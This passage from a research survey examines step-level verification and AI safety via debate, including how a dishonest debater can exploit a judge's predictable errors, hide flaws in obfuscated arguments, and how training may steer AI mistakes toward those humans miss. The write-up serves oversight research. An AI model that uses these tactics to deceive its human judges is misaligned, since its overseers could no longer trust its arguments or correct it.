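The poor result without calibration is a reason to be cautious about local checks. In this variant, the model accepted every objection from the module checks and only matched it to an original step. Some objections concerned harmless omissions or faults introduced by the rewriting. The module checks also assume that earlier results are true, so they would not normally flag a step that inherits an error, although the benchmark requires such steps to be flagged.

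During calibration on *Hard2Verify*, the model sees the entire original solution and can filter objections and report errors that the module checks missed. The full method therefore combines local checks with another reading of the whole solution. On FirstProofGradingBench, the model could not report new errors during calibration, and it could dismiss an objection only by quoting a passage of the original that supplied the missing reasoning. This makes the FirstProofGradingBench results better evidence for the module checks themselves, despite the small number of proofs.

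### When the rewrite changes the proof

A rewrite can hide an error by repairing it. Suppose the original solution to the Olympiad problem never justifies the claim about signs, but the rewriting model adds a valid argument for it. The module will pass even though the original step was wrong. The prompts forbid such repairs, but a model trained to write good mathematics may make them anyway.

A rewrite can also move an error to a different step. If the model restates the earlier result as "all nonzero elements of S have the same sign", the later lemma follows from it. The error is now in the earlier module, whose proof shows only that S does not contain both d and −d. A careful verifier would still reject the proof, but for an error in a step that was originally sound.

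The model can introduce an error just by leaving something out of its rewrite. For example, if the original has a sentence showing that every element of S is positive and the rewrite drops it, the verifier will flag a claim that the original solution had justified. In *LeanPRM*, translation into formal language similarly made valid steps fail.

Errors that a rewrite introduces are easier to catch than errors it hides. If the rewrite omits a sentence and this causes a false objection, the calibration step checks that place in the original and can find the missing sentence. No objection results when the rewrite silently corrects an error in the original, so unless the faithfulness check notices the change, someone has to find the error by rereading the original, which the module checks were meant to make easier. A language model also performs the faithfulness check, and after the last permitted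 attempt the procedure continues even if that check still reports a difference.

### Checking a proof in chunks

A simpler approach is to leave the proof unchanged and check it in pieces. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, split a proof into chunks with a fixed maximum number of lines, had a model look for errors in each chunk, and rejected the proof if the model found any. Because the chunks are split by line count, a boundary can fall in the middle of an argument.

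Checking small chunks helped models find subtle errors but wasted effort on proofs with obvious ones. In a progressive version developed to address this, the model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With n rounds, this takes at most 2ⁿ − 1 checks, or seven for three rounds.

On the 1,000 human-graded Olympiad proofs of IMO-GradingBench, three rounds of progressive checking raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of correct proofs it accepted from 92% to 85%. Any method that checks a proof several times and rejects it after one objection would produce some of this change. But Huang and colleagues also tried checking the whole proof repeatedly, and progressive checking did better with the same amount of computation.

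The researchers then read a sample of the models' rejections of proofs that the benchmark labelled correct. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5, they attributed 9 to a critical error that the graders had missed, 9 to a minor fault and 2 to a misunderstanding. For the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B, they attributed 18 of 20 to misunderstandings. They were assessing their own method, so independent mathematicians might have classified some cases differently. Still, the difference between the models is consistent with the results for premises, where weaker models also raised many more false alarms when they had less to read.

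### People judging one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the research organisation Ought tested how well people judge a step without seeing the rest of the argument. The arguments were about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with more specific subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes intended to rebut each step.

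Each participant saw one step and its rebuttals, but not the review or the other steps. Some estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true, while others estimated how likely a subclaim was given the quotes. At least four people judged each step, and a claim counted as true only if all of its steps passed.

With the claim alone, participants did no better than guessing. When they also saw the premises, the best rule for combining their estimates accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. Under this rule, one very low estimate was generally enough to reject a step. But the researchers chose the rule after seeing the results. Another reasonable rule accepted 9 of the false claims and rejected 12 of the true ones, which is little better than guessing. Participants often disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe claims, including false ones.

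The mistakes had two causes. One was that participants overlooked a gap even though they had the information they needed to notice it. For example, the conclusion of one argument was that Ebert was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world. The subclaims were that the film was political and that he was excited to see it spread, but not that he was excited because of its politics. As with the error about signs in the Olympiad solution, someone who has the premises can see that they don't support the conclusion. Ought found that participants had overlooked missing evidence in 8 of the 9 false claims accepted under this second rule.

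In other cases, the quotes were misleading without the rest of the review. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which made the claim plausible. The reviewer was describing immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence for this was spread over several passages and hard to fit into a short rebuttal.

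Further context can overturn a reasonable conclusion drawn from ordinary evidence, even when every quote is accurate, but the conclusion of a valid mathematical deduction follows from its premises whatever other facts are added. Results on mathematical reasoning may therefore make judging a step in isolation look safer than it would be in a debate about a text, a policy or a scientific finding.

No group judged the same steps with the full review available, so the experiment does not show how much accuracy participants lost by not seeing it. It therefore cannot separate the effect of context from the effect of reading skill.

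### Who chooses what the judge sees

To judge a mathematical step, a verifier needs the exact statements the step uses, the definitions and assumptions in force, and the claim the step is supposed to establish. It does not need the proofs of earlier results if someone checks those separately. But the verifier cannot select what it needs without reading the rest of the argument. In these studies, the solver, another model or a human expert selected the material for it.

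The person or system that selects the premises can cause two kinds of mistake. If it leaves out a premise, a careful verifier will find the step unsupported, as with the missing figure for March, but the solver can then supply the premise. If it misstates a premise, an invalid step can look sound, and nobody has a reason to object. The judge can reduce that risk by requiring quotations from the original argument, since comparing a quotation with its source is much easier than checking a proof.

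When an argument rests on evidence, its quotations must be accurate, and someone who has read all the evidence must also look for omitted context that would change the verdict. In a debate, the opponent does this. The second expert in Ought's experiment had the same role, but could respond only with short quotes and could not explain what the review left out.

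## What single-step error rates mean for a whole argument

People who rely on an argument need a verdict on all of it, but most published accuracy figures are for single steps. To estimate a verifier's accuracy on a whole argument from these figures, they need a rule for combining step verdicts and an assumption about how the verifier's mistakes on different steps are related.

### Rules for combining verdicts

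When a verifier gives yes-or-no verdicts, the usual rule is to reject the argument if it flags any step. A process reward model (PRM) gives scores instead, and Lightman and colleagues compared two ways of combining them: multiplying the scores and taking the lowest one. Suppose one solution has eight steps that each score 0.98, while another has seven steps that score 1 and one that scores 0.9. Multiplying the scores ranks the second solution higher (0.90 to 0.85), while taking the lowest score ranks the first higher (0.98 to 0.90).

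The table shows how often their PRM chose a solution with the right answer from 1,860 attempts at each of 500 problems.

| Treatment of neutral steps | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Count as correct | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Count as wrong | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The largest difference is 0.8 percentage points, or four problems, so the choice hardly mattered here. But this test only required the PRM to rank solutions to the same problem, which it can do well even if its scores are poor estimates of probability. Lightman and colleagues noticed that their PRM was slightly too favourable to steps, and multiplying the step scores magnifies this bias. If steps that score 0.99 are correct 97% of the time, a solution with 20 such steps scores 0.82 but has a 54% chance of being entirely correct.

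*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* uses a stricter rule that rejects an argument if any of several runs flags a step. This catches more errors but also rejects more sound arguments. If a verifier has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each correct step in each run, a sound 20-step argument has an 82% chance of passing one run but only a 20% chance of passing all eight runs.

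### How errors compound over many steps

Suppose a verifier catches 80% of wrong steps and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones, its mistakes are independent, and a single flag is enough to reject an argument. A sound 20-step argument then passes with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If one of the 20 steps is wrong, the argument passes only if the verifier misses that step and accepts the other 19, which has probability 0.2 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 7.5%.

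| Correct steps wrongly flagged | Sound 20-step argument passes | Argument with one wrong step passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 16.5% |
| 0.05% | 99.0% | 19.8% |

A verifier needs a much lower false-alarm rate for longer arguments. To pass a sound 100-step argument 95% of the time, it can wrongly flag only about 0.05% of correct steps. Among the ten verifiers in the earlier *Hard2Verify* table, the lowest rate was 1.6%, and that verifier caught only a tenth of the wrong steps.

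Flawed arguments pass more often when the verifier raises fewer false alarms, because some are rejected only due to a false alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the verifier rejects 92.5% of the flawed arguments. This includes 12.5% of all the flawed arguments, in which it misses the wrong step and flags a correct one.

A pass is much stronger evidence than a rejection. If a verifier independently accepts each correct step with probability 0.95 and each wrong step with probability 0.2, a sound argument of any length is 0.95/0.2, or 4.75, times as likely to pass as one of the same length with a single wrong step. If half of all arguments are sound and the rest have one wrong step, a 20-step argument has an 83% chance of being sound if it passes and a 41% chance if it fails. With 100 steps, the verifier rejects more than 99% of sound arguments, so a rejection barely changes the chance that an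 argument is sound.

### When mistakes are not independent

The *Hard2Verify* results show that verifiers' mistakes are not independent. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 5.6% of correct steps. At about nine steps per solution, it would have accepted about 25 of the 42 flawless solutions if its mistakes were independent, but it accepted 36. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 11.8% of correct steps and would have accepted about 14, but it accepted 34. Their false alarms must have clustered in a minority of solutions. Many were probably in solutions that did contain an error, since a verifier that places the first error too early may also reject the correct steps that follow.

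For a given average false-alarm rate, sound arguments pass more often when the false alarms are concentrated in some arguments than when they are spread evenly. If a verifier raises no false alarms on half of all arguments and flags 10% of correct steps in the other half, its average rate is 5%. A sound 20-step argument then passes 56% of the time, compared with 36% if every correct step had an independent 5% chance of being flagged.

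The chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the rates for the individual steps, even if the mistakes are related. With 100 steps at 0.05% each, that sum is 5%, so a sound argument passes at least 95% of the time. With 20 steps at 5% each, the sum is 100%, so the limit doesn't guarantee that a sound argument will ever pass.

Clustering is more harmful when a verifier misses errors. A detection rate of 80% could mean an 80% chance of catching any wrong step, or it could mean that the verifier catches the same four fifths of wrong steps every time and never catches the rest. Over eight independent runs, the first kind of verifier would miss about 3 wrong steps in a million, while the second would still miss 20%. Real verifiers fall in between. Human annotators' mistakes concentrate on hard solutions, and majority voting on *Hard2Verify* hardly helped.

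*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on using AI agents for safety research, warns that shared weights, data and training may make AI outputs more correlated than human ones. If this also applies to verdicts on reasoning steps, agreement between several models is weaker evidence than agreement between the same number of people. The forum version adds that debate and similar protocols may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

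### Average and worst-case accuracy in debate

In a debate, the judge rules on one disputed step, so errors do not multiply as they do when every step must be judged. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, they will accept a sound argument challenged at a typical step 95% of the time, whether it has 20 steps or 1,000.

However, the debaters choose which step the judge sees. Suppose the judge always gives the same verdict on the same step, and a dishonest critic can predict those verdicts. The critic will then challenge a correct step that the judge would reject, if the argument contains one. If the judge rejects 5% of correct steps and the errors are independent, a correct 20-step argument again survives only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A dishonest debater defending a false claim can also choose among flawed arguments. If the judge misses 20% of flaws, at least one of 20 flawed arguments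 has a 99% chance of getting past the judge.

Real debaters cannot predict a judge perfectly, and an honest opponent can explain a disputed step in more detail. But training rewards debaters for winning, so they may learn which mistakes a judge makes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that optimisation pressure will concentrate AI mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A judge's accuracy on the steps that trained debaters choose could be far below its average, and testing the judge on ordinary solutions would not measure this gap.

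PRM800K comes closest, because Lightman and colleagues selected solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their best PRM had rated highly, and they retrained the PRM after each round of labelling. The PRM had therefore misjudged at least one step in each selected solution, apart from occasional grading errors.

One of their examples shows how subtle these errors can be. Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. The solution counts five favourable outcomes out of 30, one per colour, and the PRM accepted this step. The correct count is ten, because Bob has two balls of the colour that Alice gave him and can return either.

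The resemblance to debate is limited in several ways:

- The selection targeted the PRM's mistakes, not those of the human labelers. A step that fools a PRM may be easy for a person.
- The model that wrote the solutions was not rewarded for fooling anyone. The researchers only picked from what it happened to produce, whereas a trained debater could learn to produce deceptive steps that are very rare in ordinary output.
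- Labelers saw the correct final answer and could expect most solutions to contain an error. A debate judge has two debaters making opposite claims and no answer to consult.

Choosing the best of many solutions also puts some optimization pressure on the scorer, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that scores highly. On the easiest fifth of the problems, a reward model trained on final answers did slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, but the PRM did not. This is encouraging for step-level training, although picking from 1,860 samples applies much less pressure than training a model to maximize the score.

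### What debate theory assumes about the judge

The main theorems about debate concern ideal judges. Irving and colleagues model the judge as an algorithm that never makes a mistake and runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. If both debaters also play perfectly, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if doing so takes exponential time.

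Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and treat whether humans judge well enough as an empirical question. They expect that above some threshold of judge performance, only the debaters' abilities limit debate, but they do not know whether people reach it. One of their concerns is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems believable. Possible remedies include using several judges, giving more weight to better ones, and identifying questions that people cannot judge reliably.

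Irving and colleagues also ask whether people can check a step that uses unfamiliar terms. In one example, the debaters agree that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. One debater then denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who knows no category theory can still see that uniqueness follows from the agreed statements. Irving and colleagues doubt that judging is always this easy, and worry that a debater could hide a flaw in a step that looks logical.

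*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) represents human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. In the simplest version of the protocol, one debater writes out the whole argument, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that place. The number of questions people must answer does not grow with the length of the argument.

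The protocol also allows for disagreement between people. Suppose an AI system reviewing studies on caffeine and learning excludes one study as flawed and estimates that three quarters of human raters would agree. If its opponent disputes the estimate, raters assess the study, and the system wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

If an argument has T steps and a dishonest debater shifts the probability at each one by about 1/T, the shifts can together change the conclusion even though each may be too small to detect. The theorem therefore requires that if no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the final answer's probability changes by less than Kδ, where K is a constant. The number of ratings needed grows with K². Even for K = 1, the constants in the protocol imply roughly 20 million ratings of the disputed step, so the theorem describes how the number of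 ratings grows and is not a practical procedure.

This protocol handles random disagreement among raters but not mistakes they share, because it treats the answer they tend to give as correct. The 2023 paper does not settle whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong on some questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still models human judgment as an oracle with one fixed answer to each question.

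### Systematic errors by the judge

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) considers a judge who is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, though no one knows which ones. He proposes a debate in which Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it, and Bob may replace the judge's answers to up to a share ε of all questions with any answers he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any errors on up to that share of questions.

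People's error rate depends on which questions they are asked. They may be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters may ask very different questions, most of which could be the kind people get wrong. Irving notes that researchers can observe which questions debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

A commenter on the post argues that if ε is a share of all possible questions, the questions relevant to any one claim may be so few that Bob can override all the relevant answers. Alice could then lose even when she is right. Another comment suggests estimating ε by having larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample of questions. This would work only where extra effort gives more accurate answers.

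The judge's mistakes can also compound during training, even though each debate has only one ruling. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who must learn the judge's standards from verdicts, without ever seeing the true answers. Lechner and colleagues prove that for every constant d above 1, there are problems on which the best learning method makes at most d mistakes in total with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts can force any learner to make on the order of dk mistakes.

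In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each prediction, the learner can keep the extra mistakes from k wrong labels to about k, plus a term that grows more slowly than k. Debaters can do much worse than such a learner, and their error rate can stay several times higher than the judge's. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that typical debates are this fragile.

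### Obfuscated arguments

A judge who can assess any single step correctly may still miss a flaw in the whole argument, because someone has to find the wrong step first. In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater presents an argument that both debaters know is flawed, but neither can locate the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit the problem to a 2020 post by Beth Barnes and note that it arose naturally in earlier experiments.

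Their example uses a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows the number is not prime, but no known efficient method finds its factors. Alice falsely claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob knows at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to know which. Whichever range he challenges, Alice divides it again, until the judge has a single candidate to check. The judge can do this perfectly, but Bob has almost certainly led the debate to a number that is not a factor, so Alice wins.

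If Alice splits each claim into ten subclaims, six levels deep, and only one path leads to the flaw, Bob will find it by guessing in about one debate in a million. Training would therefore almost never penalise Alice for the false claim.

The 2023 protocol avoids this problem by requiring the debater to write out the full argument in steps that a person could check. For a large software change, the debater would have to explain in detail why every part of the code works. This gives up one of the main attractions of debate, that debaters only need to expand the part in dispute.

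### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, a newer protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice bets that Bob's estimate is too high or too low, or makes no bet. She then divides the claim into a few subclaims.
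3. Bob gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims. Together, these imply a new probability for the original claim, and Alice's bet pays according to how far it differs from his earlier estimate.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat the process with it.
5. At the last level, a human judges the claim, and Alice's bet pays according to the gap between the verdict and Bob's estimate.

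Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, and both players know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still say that they can't all be true. He can therefore reject the main claim without locating the flaw. If Alice takes one subclaim to the judge and bets that 90% is too low, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so on average she gains nothing.

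Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average gain from false claims. Bob's strategy needs more computation than Alice's, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, so Alice can make only a few at a time. The proof's procedure for constructing Bob's strategy requires the true answers, so in practice training would have to find it.

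#### The stability condition

An honest Alice can lose if her argument depends too precisely on its parts. Bob could make the main claim seem false by assigning slightly low probabilities to many subclaims, with none far enough off for Alice to gain much by challenging it. The protocol therefore guarantees her a reward only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities don't greatly change the probability of the main claim.

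An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. This must hold however the errors are related. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected this definition after a mistake in an earlier version invalidated their main theorem.

One example of a stable argument is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4 whether there are 30 studies or 3,000.

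A chain of deductions is much less stable. If an argument needs all 20 of its steps, each step is wrong 5% of the time, and no two are ever wrong at once, then the argument always contains an error, so ρ = 20, the number of steps. The same limit applies to false alarms, where the chance of at least one error can be as high as the sum of the individual rates.

Stability also affects how many debates training requires. With d levels, researchers need on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful training signal, compared with qᵈ when Bob guesses among q subclaims at each level. This is far fewer debates if ρ is much smaller than q, but for a chain in which every subclaim is necessary, ρ equals q and the number is the same. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical proofs may be unsuitable for this reason, and that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the protocol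 for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. However, most measurements of how accurately steps are judged come from mathematics.

If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, because the protocol cannot distinguish true claims from false ones when both rest on unstable arguments.

The guarantee is also an average over questions, so the judge can still pick the wrong side in some debates. It can require very reliable debaters. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the theorem guarantees correct answers to more than 95% of questions if Alice has a stable argument and can answer all of its subclaims, with each condition failing on at most about 1 question in 25,600.

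The protocol still depends on the human judge's verdict at the last level. If the judge makes a predictable mistake there, both debaters are rewarded for predicting it, just as they would be for predicting a correct verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors to future work.
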